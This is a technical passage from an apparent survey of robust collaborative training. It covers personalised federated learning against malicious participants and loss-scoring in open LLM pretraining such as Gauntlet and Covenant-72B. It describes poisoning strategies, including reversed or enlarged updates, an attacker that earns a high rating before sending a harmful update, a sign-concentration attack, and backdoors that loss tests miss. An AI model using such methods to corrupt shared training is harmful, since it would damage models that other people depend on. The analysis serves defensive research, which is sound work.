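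The new rule's lowest accuracy was 92.1%, while each of the other rules tested fell to about 10% under at least one attack. This is strong evidence that the new rule can withstand large malicious updates even when participants have quite different data. The researchers enlarged the inner-product attack so that its updates would be longer than honest ones. But the Huber rule did better against the two attacks whose updates stayed within the range of honest ones.

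The new rule's worst-case guarantee is no better either. Wang and colleagues prove the same upper limit on the error ratio for both rules, 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))). With a fifth of participants malicious, this limit is 4, or 12 times the minimum for any rule. Their bias result applies to updates outside the radius, which a careful attacker has no reason to send.

Such an attacker may go undetected even over many rounds. Wang and colleagues have participants send running averages of their gradients, which reduces the random noise that an attacker can hide in. But as Allouah and colleagues point out, reducing noise helps much less when participants have different data. Those differences persist from round to round, so an attacker who imitates an honest participant with unusual data can keep pushing the model in the same direction.

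## Letting each participant decide how much to collaborate

With a single shared model, the server has to choose one level of protection for everyone. In personalised training, each participant keeps its own model and decides how much the others can influence it. A hospital with many records can rely mostly on its own data, while a small one can rely more on the other participants.

### A simplified example

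Suppose a participant wants to estimate one number. An estimate from its own data has an expected squared error of 0.1. The shared estimate has an expected squared error of B for this participant, which includes the effects of both heterogeneity and malicious influence. The participant gives the shared estimate a weight of w and its own a weight of 1 − w. If the two errors are independent and its own averages zero, the combined squared error is

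0.1(1 − w)² + Bw².

This is lowest when w = 0.1/(0.1 + B).

| B | Best weight on the shared estimate | Combined error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

Relying wholly on the shared estimate is worse than working alone once B exceeds 0.1. A participant that could only accept or reject the shared estimate would therefore reject it at B = 0.4 and have an error of 0.1. Giving it a weight of one fifth would instead reduce the error to 0.08.

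The participant can also calculate how much error caution adds. If it fears that B is 0.4, it uses a weight of 0.2. If B is actually 0.02, its error is 0.065, well above the best possible 0.017 but still lower than if it worked alone. Using a weight of 0.83 when B is 0.4 is a worse mistake, because it gives an error of 0.28, almost three times the error of working alone. With a weight of 0.83, collaborating is worse than working alone once B exceeds 0.14, whereas with a weight of 0.2 the threshold is 0.9.

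Participants still need a robust rule to limit the error in the shared estimate, because any fixed weight above zero lets some of that error through. The weight affects only what a participant receives, so if the robust rule drops a hospital with unusual patients, the other hospitals still learn nothing from it. That hospital can protect itself from a shared model that doesn't suit it, but only by training almost alone.

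### Interpolating between local and shared training

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, apply this idea to training. Participant i looks for the model θ that minimises

(1 − λ)L_i(θ) + λL_H(θ),

where L_i is its loss on its own data, L_H is the average loss of all honest participants, and λ is the level of collaboration. At λ = 0 it trains alone, and at λ = 1 it does ordinary collaborative training. It can't calculate L_H because it doesn't know who is honest, so in each round it does the following:

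1. It sends its current model to all the others.
2. Each of them returns the gradient of its own loss at that model. Malicious participants may return anything.
3. It combines the gradients with a robust rule to get an estimate R.
4. It takes a step against (1 − λ)g + λR, where g is its own gradient.

Allouah and colleagues first analyse the estimation of an average. Each participant has m examples with variance σ², so its own estimate has a squared error of a = σ²/m. Minimising their upper limit on the error gives, when there are many honest participants,

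λ* = a/(a + κa + d² + κΔ²).

Here d is the distance between the participant's true average and the mean of all honest participants' true averages, Δ² is the variance of those true averages, and κ is the robust rule's worst-case error ratio. This is the formula from the simplified example, with B = κa + d² + κΔ². The d² term comes from heterogeneity alone, and the terms with κ come from the presence of malicious participants.

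In a simulation, 600 participants had 20 examples each, with σ = 15 and true averages that varied with a standard deviation of 2. The formula gives a best λ of 0.74 with no malicious participants, 0.59 with 100 and 0.49 with 150. The levels that worked best in the simulation followed similar trends. With 150 malicious participants, the best level halved the error compared with working alone. When the researchers made the examples noisier, the best level rose but never reached 1. They found these levels by comparing the estimates with the true averages, which real participants would not know.

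### When full collaboration is worse

For classifiers that sort examples into two classes, Allouah and colleagues prove that after enough training, the amount by which a participant's loss exceeds the lowest possible is at most

5LκG²λ²/μ² + 2Φλ + (sampling error).

L and μ are upper and lower bounds on the loss's curvature, and G² bounds the disagreement between honest gradients. Φ limits how far any model's loss on the participant's kind of data can differ from its average loss across honest participants. The λ² term is the damage from malicious participants, so halving λ cuts this damage to a quarter. The Φ term is the harm from learning from data unlike the participant's own. Sampling error comes from having too few examples, and more collaboration reduces it.

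Ignoring constants, the best level is about

λ* ≈ (√(P/m) − Φ) / ((f/n)G²),

cut off at 0 and 1, where P measures the flexibility of the class of models and f of the n participants are malicious. Suppose √(P/m) is 0.1, Φ is 0.04 and G² is 1. The best level is then 0.6 if a tenth of the participants are malicious and 0.3 if a fifth are. If Φ were above 0.1, the participant should train alone. Full collaboration is best only if √(P/m) exceeds Φ by at least (f/n)G², which requires scarce data, similar participants or few attackers.

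These conditions come from comparing upper limits on loss, and the proof requires a convex loss, so a participant can't use them to set λ exactly for a neural network. The experiments are more direct evidence that full collaboration can be worse than partial collaboration. Allouah and colleagues trained a neural network on MNIST and a simpler classifier on a phishing-detection dataset. Three, six or nine of the 20 participants sent reversed gradients, and each honest participant tested its model on data with the same mix of classes as its own.

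With nine malicious participants, full collaboration gave less than 50% accuracy. On MNIST, a collaboration level strictly between 0 and 1 worked best when there were three or six malicious participants and little local data. On the phishing data, as participants had more examples, fewer attackers were enough to make training alone better than full collaboration.

The method takes a lot of computation and communication because every participant runs its own version of collaborative training. With 20 participants, they exchange 380 gradients per round instead of sending 20 to a server. Each participant also reveals its individual gradients to all the others, including the malicious ones, which increases the privacy risk.

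### Ditto

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, had earlier proposed a cheaper form of personalised training. The server trains a shared model w in the usual way, and each participant also trains a personal model v to minimise

F(v) + (c/2)‖v − w‖²,

where F is its own loss and c sets how strongly the shared model pulls on the personal one. At c = 0 the participant trains alone, and as c grows, v approaches w. Participants send the server nothing beyond their ordinary updates.

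Li and colleagues derive the best value of c for estimating one number. Their result also matches the simplified example, with

B = τ² + K_a(τ_a² − τ²)/(K(K − 1)),

where K_a of the K participants are malicious, and τ² and τ_a² are the variances of the honest and malicious participants' true values. If 20 of 100 participants are malicious and τ_a² is 100 times τ², B is only 20% higher than it would be without an attack. The effect is so small because the analysis assumes that malicious values scatter at random around the same centre as honest ones, so they mostly cancel out. Attackers who all pushed in one direction would do much more damage. Allouah and colleagues likewise object that this theory covers only linear regression and random noise.

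The experiments included stronger attacks. The table gives honest participants' average accuracy, in per cent, on Fashion-MNIST and handwritten characters. The shared model came from plain averaging.

| Dataset | Attack (malicious share) | Shared model | Training alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 91.1 | 87.6 | 94.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wrong labels (80%) | 75.3 | 87.9 | 90.7 |
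| Fashion-MNIST | Enlarged updates (50%) | 27.5 | 87.6 | 87.3 |
| Characters | None | 80.4 | 62.8 | 83.4 |
| Characters | Wrong labels (80%) | 57.4 | 60.7 | 67.2 |
| Characters | Enlarged updates (20%) | 31.4 | 62.0 | 61.3 |

Ditto beat both alternatives even when 80% of participants had wrong labels. When enlarged updates ruined the shared model, Ditto did slightly worse than training alone.

A robust rule can preserve more of the benefit. When 10% of participants sent enlarged updates in the character test, clipping alone reached 79.5%, Ditto alone 69.5%, and the two together 81.3%. When 20% did, clipping alone fell to 6.1%, but the combination reached 67.2%.

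### Newer methods

*Personalized and Resilient Distributed Learning Through Opinion Dynamics* (Ballotta, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach for peer-to-peer learning. Each participant trains one model alone and another with its neighbours, then takes a weighted average of the two. If every participant gives the model it trained alone a weight of s, the limit on malicious influence is proportional to 1 − s. Because the participants use ordinary averaging, this result assumes that the malicious disturbances are bounded in size.

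In tests on MNIST, ten of 100 participants added noise to the models they sent. When each participant lacked examples of five of the ten digits, giving the local model a quarter of the weight worked clearly better than either full collaboration or training alone. But everyone used the same weight, and Ballotta and colleagues leave open how participants should choose their own. They warn that a poor choice could weaken the protection.

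A participant can also share only part of its model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* by Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), participants share the layers that turn an input into features, but each keeps its own final layer, which turns those features into an answer. In each round, a participant first fits its final layer to its own data, then sends the server a gradient for the shared layers. The server uses a robust rule to combine these gradients.

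If the same features suit everyone, the personal layers account for most of the differences between participants, and honest participants' gradients become more alike as training continues. Toso and colleagues prove an error bound with no lasting term for heterogeneity, so this method avoids the error limit that applies to a single shared model. The proof assumes that suitable common features exist, that training starts close to them, that participants have enough examples and that the malicious share is small. A hospital whose scans require different features would not meet the first assumption.

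In one test on CIFAR-10, each participant had images from only two classes, and 50 honest and five malicious participants took part in each round. When the attackers copied an honest participant, a common model reached 46.4% accuracy and the partly personal models reached 88.5%. On handwritten characters, the figures were 70.3% and 92.4%. Part of the CIFAR-10 gain probably comes from an easier task, because a personal layer only has to separate two classes, and guessing between them would be right about 50% of the time. The comparison with a common model doesn't show how much participants gained over training alone.

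### Knowing how much to trust the others

All these methods work best if a participant knows how good the shared model is for its own purposes. It can test the model on examples held out of training, but a participant with few examples can't spare many. Even if the Brazilian hospital with 86 patients had used all its records for testing, the guaranteed margin of error would have been about 15 percentage points. Testing several levels of collaboration on the same records might still reveal a very large gain, but the participants that could learn the most are often the least able to measure how much to rely on others.

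Li and colleagues had to work around this problem in their Ditto experiments. Most participants used their own validation data to choose the strength of the pull from three values, but those with fewer than four validation examples used a fixed value. The researchers also assumed that participants could tell whether an attack was strong.

*Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning* (2026) reduces how much a participant has to learn from its validation data. The participant combines its neighbours' predictions using one trust weight per neighbour, so the risk of overfitting depends on the number of neighbours rather than the size of their models. If the neighbours' predictions help little, training moves back towards the participant's own data. In *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients*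 (2025), participants adjust their collaboration as their gradients change. The theory assumes exact gradients, but in practice participants have only noisy estimates.

Alternatively, the server can estimate the quality of what it sends. Managoli, Prabhakaran and Diggavi (2025), in *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, study participants who belong to several equally common groups. Each has one noisy observation with variance 1 and wants to know its group's average. The server discards isolated observations, clusters the rest, and sends out an estimate and a quality score for each cluster. The score depends on whether the cluster contains more observations than honest participants alone should produce. A participant then weights the nearest estimate by its score, or uses its own observation if no estimate is close enough.

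Working alone, participants have an average squared error of 1. With many participants and one malicious participant for every ten honest ones, the method reduces this to about 0.1, and no method can guarantee less than about 0.02. The gain is only an average, because attackers can still outnumber an entire group and deprive its members of any benefit. The setting is much easier than real training because the server sees everyone's observations and knows their variance, and the proof requires the groups' averages to be at least 13.5 standard deviations apart.

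A participant may also be wrong to trust a shared model that does well on the participant's own data. If the model contains a backdoor, the participant could measure a small B, give the model a high weight and take on most of the backdoor. Li and colleagues left backdoors to future work.

Even with more data, a participant may not be able to work out whom to trust. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, prove that in some cases no method can guarantee better results than the participant's own examples allow, although a method given a ranking of the other sources by usefulness could do much better. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, show that methods without such information can still fall short of the best achievable result, however many examples each source provides. This holds even if the same classifier is best for every source.

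The proofs require the number of sources to grow exponentially with the number of examples per source, so they don't rule out success for 20 hospitals with thousands of records each. Hanneke and Xu suggest using outside information about which datasets are cleaner or more relevant. For example, a small hospital might know which other hospitals treat similar patients, even if it has too few records to learn this from the data.

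## Loss scoring in open training of language models

Hospitals train models together because each has records that the others lack. Groups training a large language model on public text have a different reason to collaborate, since anyone can download the text but few can afford the hardware. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that institutions pool their spare processors (GPUs) for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model to narrower tasks, they would bring private data that may differ widely between institutions.

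Some projects let anyone on the internet join a pretraining run. They also pay participants, which gives people a reason to send worthless updates as well as harmful ones. A system called Gauntlet uses changes in loss to decide whose updates count and how much each participant earns.

### A round of Gauntlet

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, built Gauntlet on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in digital tokens. They call the evaluator a validator. Every participant keeps a copy of the same model, and a round works as follows:

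1. Each participant trains on text that the protocol assigns to it, and on other text if it wishes. It compresses its update and uploads it to cloud storage during a short time window.
2. The validator runs quick checks on many participants, looking for updates that are late, missing or in the wrong format. It also compares a few of each participant's parameters with its own, to estimate how many steps apart the two models are. The limit is three.
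3. It picks a few participants at random and measures how much each one's update lowers the loss.
4. It revises the participants' scores, which determine their pay.
5. The participants average the updates from those with the highest scores and apply the result to their own copies of the model.

The measurement in step 3, called LossScore, is

L(θ; D) − L(θ − βΔ; D),

where θ is the current model, Δ is the participant's update and D is a small random batch of training text. A positive score means that the loss fell. The step size β is smaller than the learning rate, because one participant's update is noisier than an average of many. Lidin and colleagues found that larger steps produced more negative scores and less consistent rankings.

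This is Zeno's score without the penalty for size. Zeno's server tests every update before averaging, but in Gauntlet's main run the validator tested only five participants per round, while 15 updates went into the average. At least ten of those 15 therefore entered the model without a loss test, selected based on their senders' past results.

### Ratings and the test for real work

LossScore varies greatly from round to round, even for a participant that never changes its method. Rankings within a round are more reliable, and participants that processed more data tended to rank higher. The validator therefore treats each round of tests as a match and updates the participants' ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players of multiplayer games. Like chess ratings, these ratings can be used to compare participants that have never been in the same match.

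A good rating doesn't prove that a participant did any work. Everyone can read the uploaded updates, so a participant could copy someone else's, or register several times and send the same update under each name. To catch this, the validator also measures the fall in loss on the participant's assigned text. Training usually helps most on the text a model trained on, so this fall should be larger than the fall on random text. The validator keeps a running average,

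μ ← γμ + (1 − γ)s,

where s is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped more on the random text. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old results fade.

A participant that ignores its assigned text should get +1 about half the time, so its μ stays near zero. One that trains on the text and gets +1 in 80% of comparisons has an average μ of 0.6. If γ is 0.9, the first participant's μ is typically about 0.23 above or below zero by chance. A long record therefore separates the two much better than a single comparison.

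A participant's overall score is μ times its rating. Each failed quick check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut μ by about three-quarters. Pay is proportional to the square of the gap between a participant's score and the lowest score, so doubling the gap quadruples the pay. This encourages people to put all their hardware behind one strong participant instead of registering several weak ones.

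Because s records only which fall in loss was larger, a participant might be able to score well by copying most of another participant's update and adding a little training on its own assigned text. Lidin and colleagues do not report testing this.

### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds, without approving or identifying any participant. They gave participants a script that processed about 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per round. Participants could change the script, and a participant with one fast GPU had time to process more tokens each round.

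For comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained a similar model conventionally, with 15 participants processing 400,000 tokens each. Loss fell faster in the open run during the first half of training, but the final models performed about equally well. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. On questions about the physical world, the open model scored 71.4% and the conventional model 71.9%. On easy science questions, the open model scored 59.2% and the conventional model 58.9%. The open run may have needed more data to reach these results. The researchers estimate that its participants processed between 100 and 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion in the conventional run.

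One simulation had three participants. One used the default settings, one processed twice as much data, and one paused for three rounds and carried on from an outdated model. The ratings quickly put the participant that processed more data ahead and the one with the outdated model behind.

These simulations tested effort and faults, but not attacks. To limit attacks, the participants scale all updates to the same length before averaging them. Lidin and colleagues write that this greatly reduced the influence of faulty and malicious participants in practice, but they give no figures. They acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a bad update can enter the model before the validator lowers its sender's score.

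### Covenant-72B

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, then used Gauntlet in training a model 60 times larger, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Each participant needed at least eight B200 GPUs, among the most powerful made for data centres. In each round, a participant took 30 training steps on its own copy of the model over 20 minutes, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, heavily rounded. Exchanging and combining the updates took about 70 seconds.

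At least 70 participants contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 were active in each round and Gauntlet selected 16.9 of them, so it left out about 31% of the updates. Some were left out because of a limit of 20 per round, and others because they failed the checks, scored badly or looked like copies. The figures do not show how many of the rejected updates were harmful and how many were honest work.

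Before averaging, the participants scaled each update relative to the median length for the round, so that nobody could dominate by sending a very large one. This limits an update's size but not its direction. Suppose 16 honest updates are identical and a malicious one of the same length points the opposite way. The average then keeps 15/17 of the honest length, so training slows only a little. In practice, honest updates differ and partly cancel out, while an attacker can push in the same direction every round, so the attacker's influence could be greater than in this example.

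The table compares the finished model with two models trained in data centres, K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, and with INTELLECT-1, which approved participants trained over the internet. Each score is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without being given worked examples.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
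| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| PIQA (physical world) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
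| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. The models used different text and training methods, so the table cannot isolate how letting anyone take part affected Covenant-72B's scores. LLaMA-2 is also a modest standard, since it dates from 2023. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, writes that people would have enjoyed Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it seems a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

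The scores show that no participant did serious, lasting damage to the model's general abilities. They would not reveal a backdoor, and they provide little evidence of how well Gauntlet resists a determined attacker, because nobody knows whether one took part.

### Why the conflict is milder

Gauntlet's validator is in the position that Raynal and Troncoso describe. It can judge updates well because it draws its test batches from the same text collection that the protocol assigns to participants. Their data therefore gives it almost no new information, though it still needs their computing power.

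In the training of Covenant-72B, a participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes at the standard pace. Not counting communication, one participant alone would have needed about three and a half years to process 1.1 trillion tokens, while 17 could do it in about 11 weeks. Testing an update takes far less work than producing one, since the validator only has to measure the loss on a few small batches.

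Assigning the data also makes honest participants easier to recognise. Their updates differ mainly by chance, so an update that does much worse than the others is more likely to be faulty or malicious than to come from unusual but valuable data. The volunteer-computing example for Zeno relied on a similar arrangement. When the data is assigned, wrongly excluding an honest participant mainly wastes computing time.

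### If participants brought private data

Suppose a hospital joined such a run with its own clinical notes. An ordinary participant's update lowers the loss by 0.001 on all kinds of text. The hospital's update lowers the loss on clinical notes by 0.1 and doesn't change the loss on other text. If clinical notes make up 0.1% of the validator's text, the hospital's average LossScore is 0.0001, a tenth of the ordinary participant's. Most small batches would contain no clinical notes, and on those the hospital would score zero. Since Gauntlet selects participants by rank, it would probably exclude the hospital even though the hospital's update does no harm.

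The test for real work would also fail, because the validator can't measure an update's effect on private notes unless the hospital shares them. A hospital that trained mainly on its notes would look like a participant that had ignored its assigned text. Scaling would also reduce the influence of honest updates if private data made them unusually long. Lidin and colleagues expect valid updates to have similar lengths because they assume that each participant trains on a random sample of the same text.

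Luo and colleagues identify a similar problem in a later stage of training, when a model learns from people's judgements about which answers are better. These judgements are often private and differ between institutions, and the researchers consider it an open problem how to combine them without averaging away their diversity. They also leave open whether robust rules such as the median and the trimmed mean keep their guarantees for models of this size.

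### What the score can miss

Even with shared data, small samples make loss scores noisy. OpenSkill reduces this noise by combining results from many rounds, but that doesn't help against a backdoor triggered only by a phrase that the test text doesn't contain.

Relying on past results also means that a participant could do honest work until it had a high rating, then send a harmful update. If the validator tested five of 30 active participants at random, it would have a one-in-six chance of testing that update. Even if it tested the update, one bad result might not lower the rating enough to keep the update out.

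The validator also tests updates one at a time, although the model receives their average. If all 15 selected participants found the same improvement, each would get full credit for it, while an update that added something different might rank lower. As with Zeno, averaging updates that each lower a neural network's loss can raise the loss.

In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, Gauntlet's test of an update handled signs differently from the real training step. In the test, the validator moved every parameter by the same amount and used only the update's signs to choose the direction. For the real step, participants averaged the updates first and then took the signs of the result. An attacker could therefore put nearly all of its update's length into a few values and outweigh everyone else on those parameters.

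Suppose 14 honest participants spread their updates evenly over N values, and every update has length 1. Each honest value has size 1/√N, so 14 of them add up to at most 14/√N. If the attacker concentrates its update on n values, each has size 1/√n, which is larger than 14/√N when n is less than N/196. The attacker could choose the sign of about 0.5% of the values even if all the honest participants disagreed. Its score would depend mainly on the other 99.5%, where it could send tiny values with the right signs. This calculation leaves out compression, and Lidin and colleagues do not report such an attack. Their update rule for Covenant-72B does not take signs after averaging.

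Payment may also reward quick reductions in loss that do not always help in the long run. Learn Bittensor, a website for prospective participants in the network, warned that anyone who ran only the default code would lose their place, so participants had to find changes that raised their scores. Reducing the learning rate, for example, often lowers the loss at once but slows later progress. Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants in the 1.2-billion-parameter run may have tuned their settings for immediate gains. This could help explain why the run had an early lead over conventional training but ended with a similar model.

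### Trust in the validator

Bittensor is meant to spread the validator's power among several people. Each validator stakes tokens that it can lose for dishonest or faulty work, and the network combines their scores to set payments. But for simplicity, Lidin and colleagues let the validator with the largest stake choose the 15 participants whose updates counted. That validator also supplied the saved copies of the model that newcomers started from. No scoring formula would stop a dishonest validator in that position from selecting its accomplices or handing out a corrupted model.

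In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company that had led the 72-billion-parameter run, left Bittensor in a dispute over control of the network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves held authority over the whole network. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending token payments. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Both men co-wrote the Gauntlet paper. The allegations were about money and governance, and do not suggest that anyone falsified the loss scores.

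### Later designs

Within days, a new system called Teutonic had replaced Gauntlet in that part of the network, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*. Each participant now trains a complete challenger from the current best model, rather than sending updates for averaging. The challenger replaces that model only if it lowers the loss by a statistically convincing amount. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I*, which describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained this way, reports that challengers won 203 of 2,163 contests between June and August 2026.

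This avoids the problem of testing updates separately but applying them together, because everyone adopts the exact model that passed the test. It also wastes work, because the winning model includes nothing from the 1,960 challengers that lost. With so many contests, some challengers may have won by luck. If 1% of the challengers that were no better than the current model had passed, about 20 would have won this way. The developers chose the 191st winner as the best model rather than the last one, which suggests that later winners were not always real improvements.

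Loss scoring is harder when no participant holds the whole model. In pipeline training, each participant runs only a few of the model's layers and passes the results on, so the final loss depends on everyone along the route. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, propose dividing credit among participants by sampling different routes through them and comparing the routes' losses. A participant whose routes regularly have high losses would then come under suspicion, even though each loss also reflects other participants' work.

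In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) screened participants instead of scoring their updates. They trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 330 machines from outside contributors. The loss stayed close to that of a conventional run. Before admitting a machine, their company, Pluralis, checks its hardware and connection, identifies its owner, and verifies that it is running an unmodified copy of the software. Contributors can run only the middle layers of the model, and only the company's own machines average the parameters.

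An honest machine does not have to prove that its work is useful in every round, so a noisy loss score cannot exclude it. But contributors are not allowed to improve the software, which Gauntlet encourages them to do, and they have to trust Pluralis with both admission and averaging. In one set of tests, Avraham and colleagues disconnected machines while they were exchanging parameters, and training recovered within a few rounds. Protection against a different threat, a machine that stays connected and sends false parameters, depends largely on whether Pluralis can recognise altered software on a computer it does not control.
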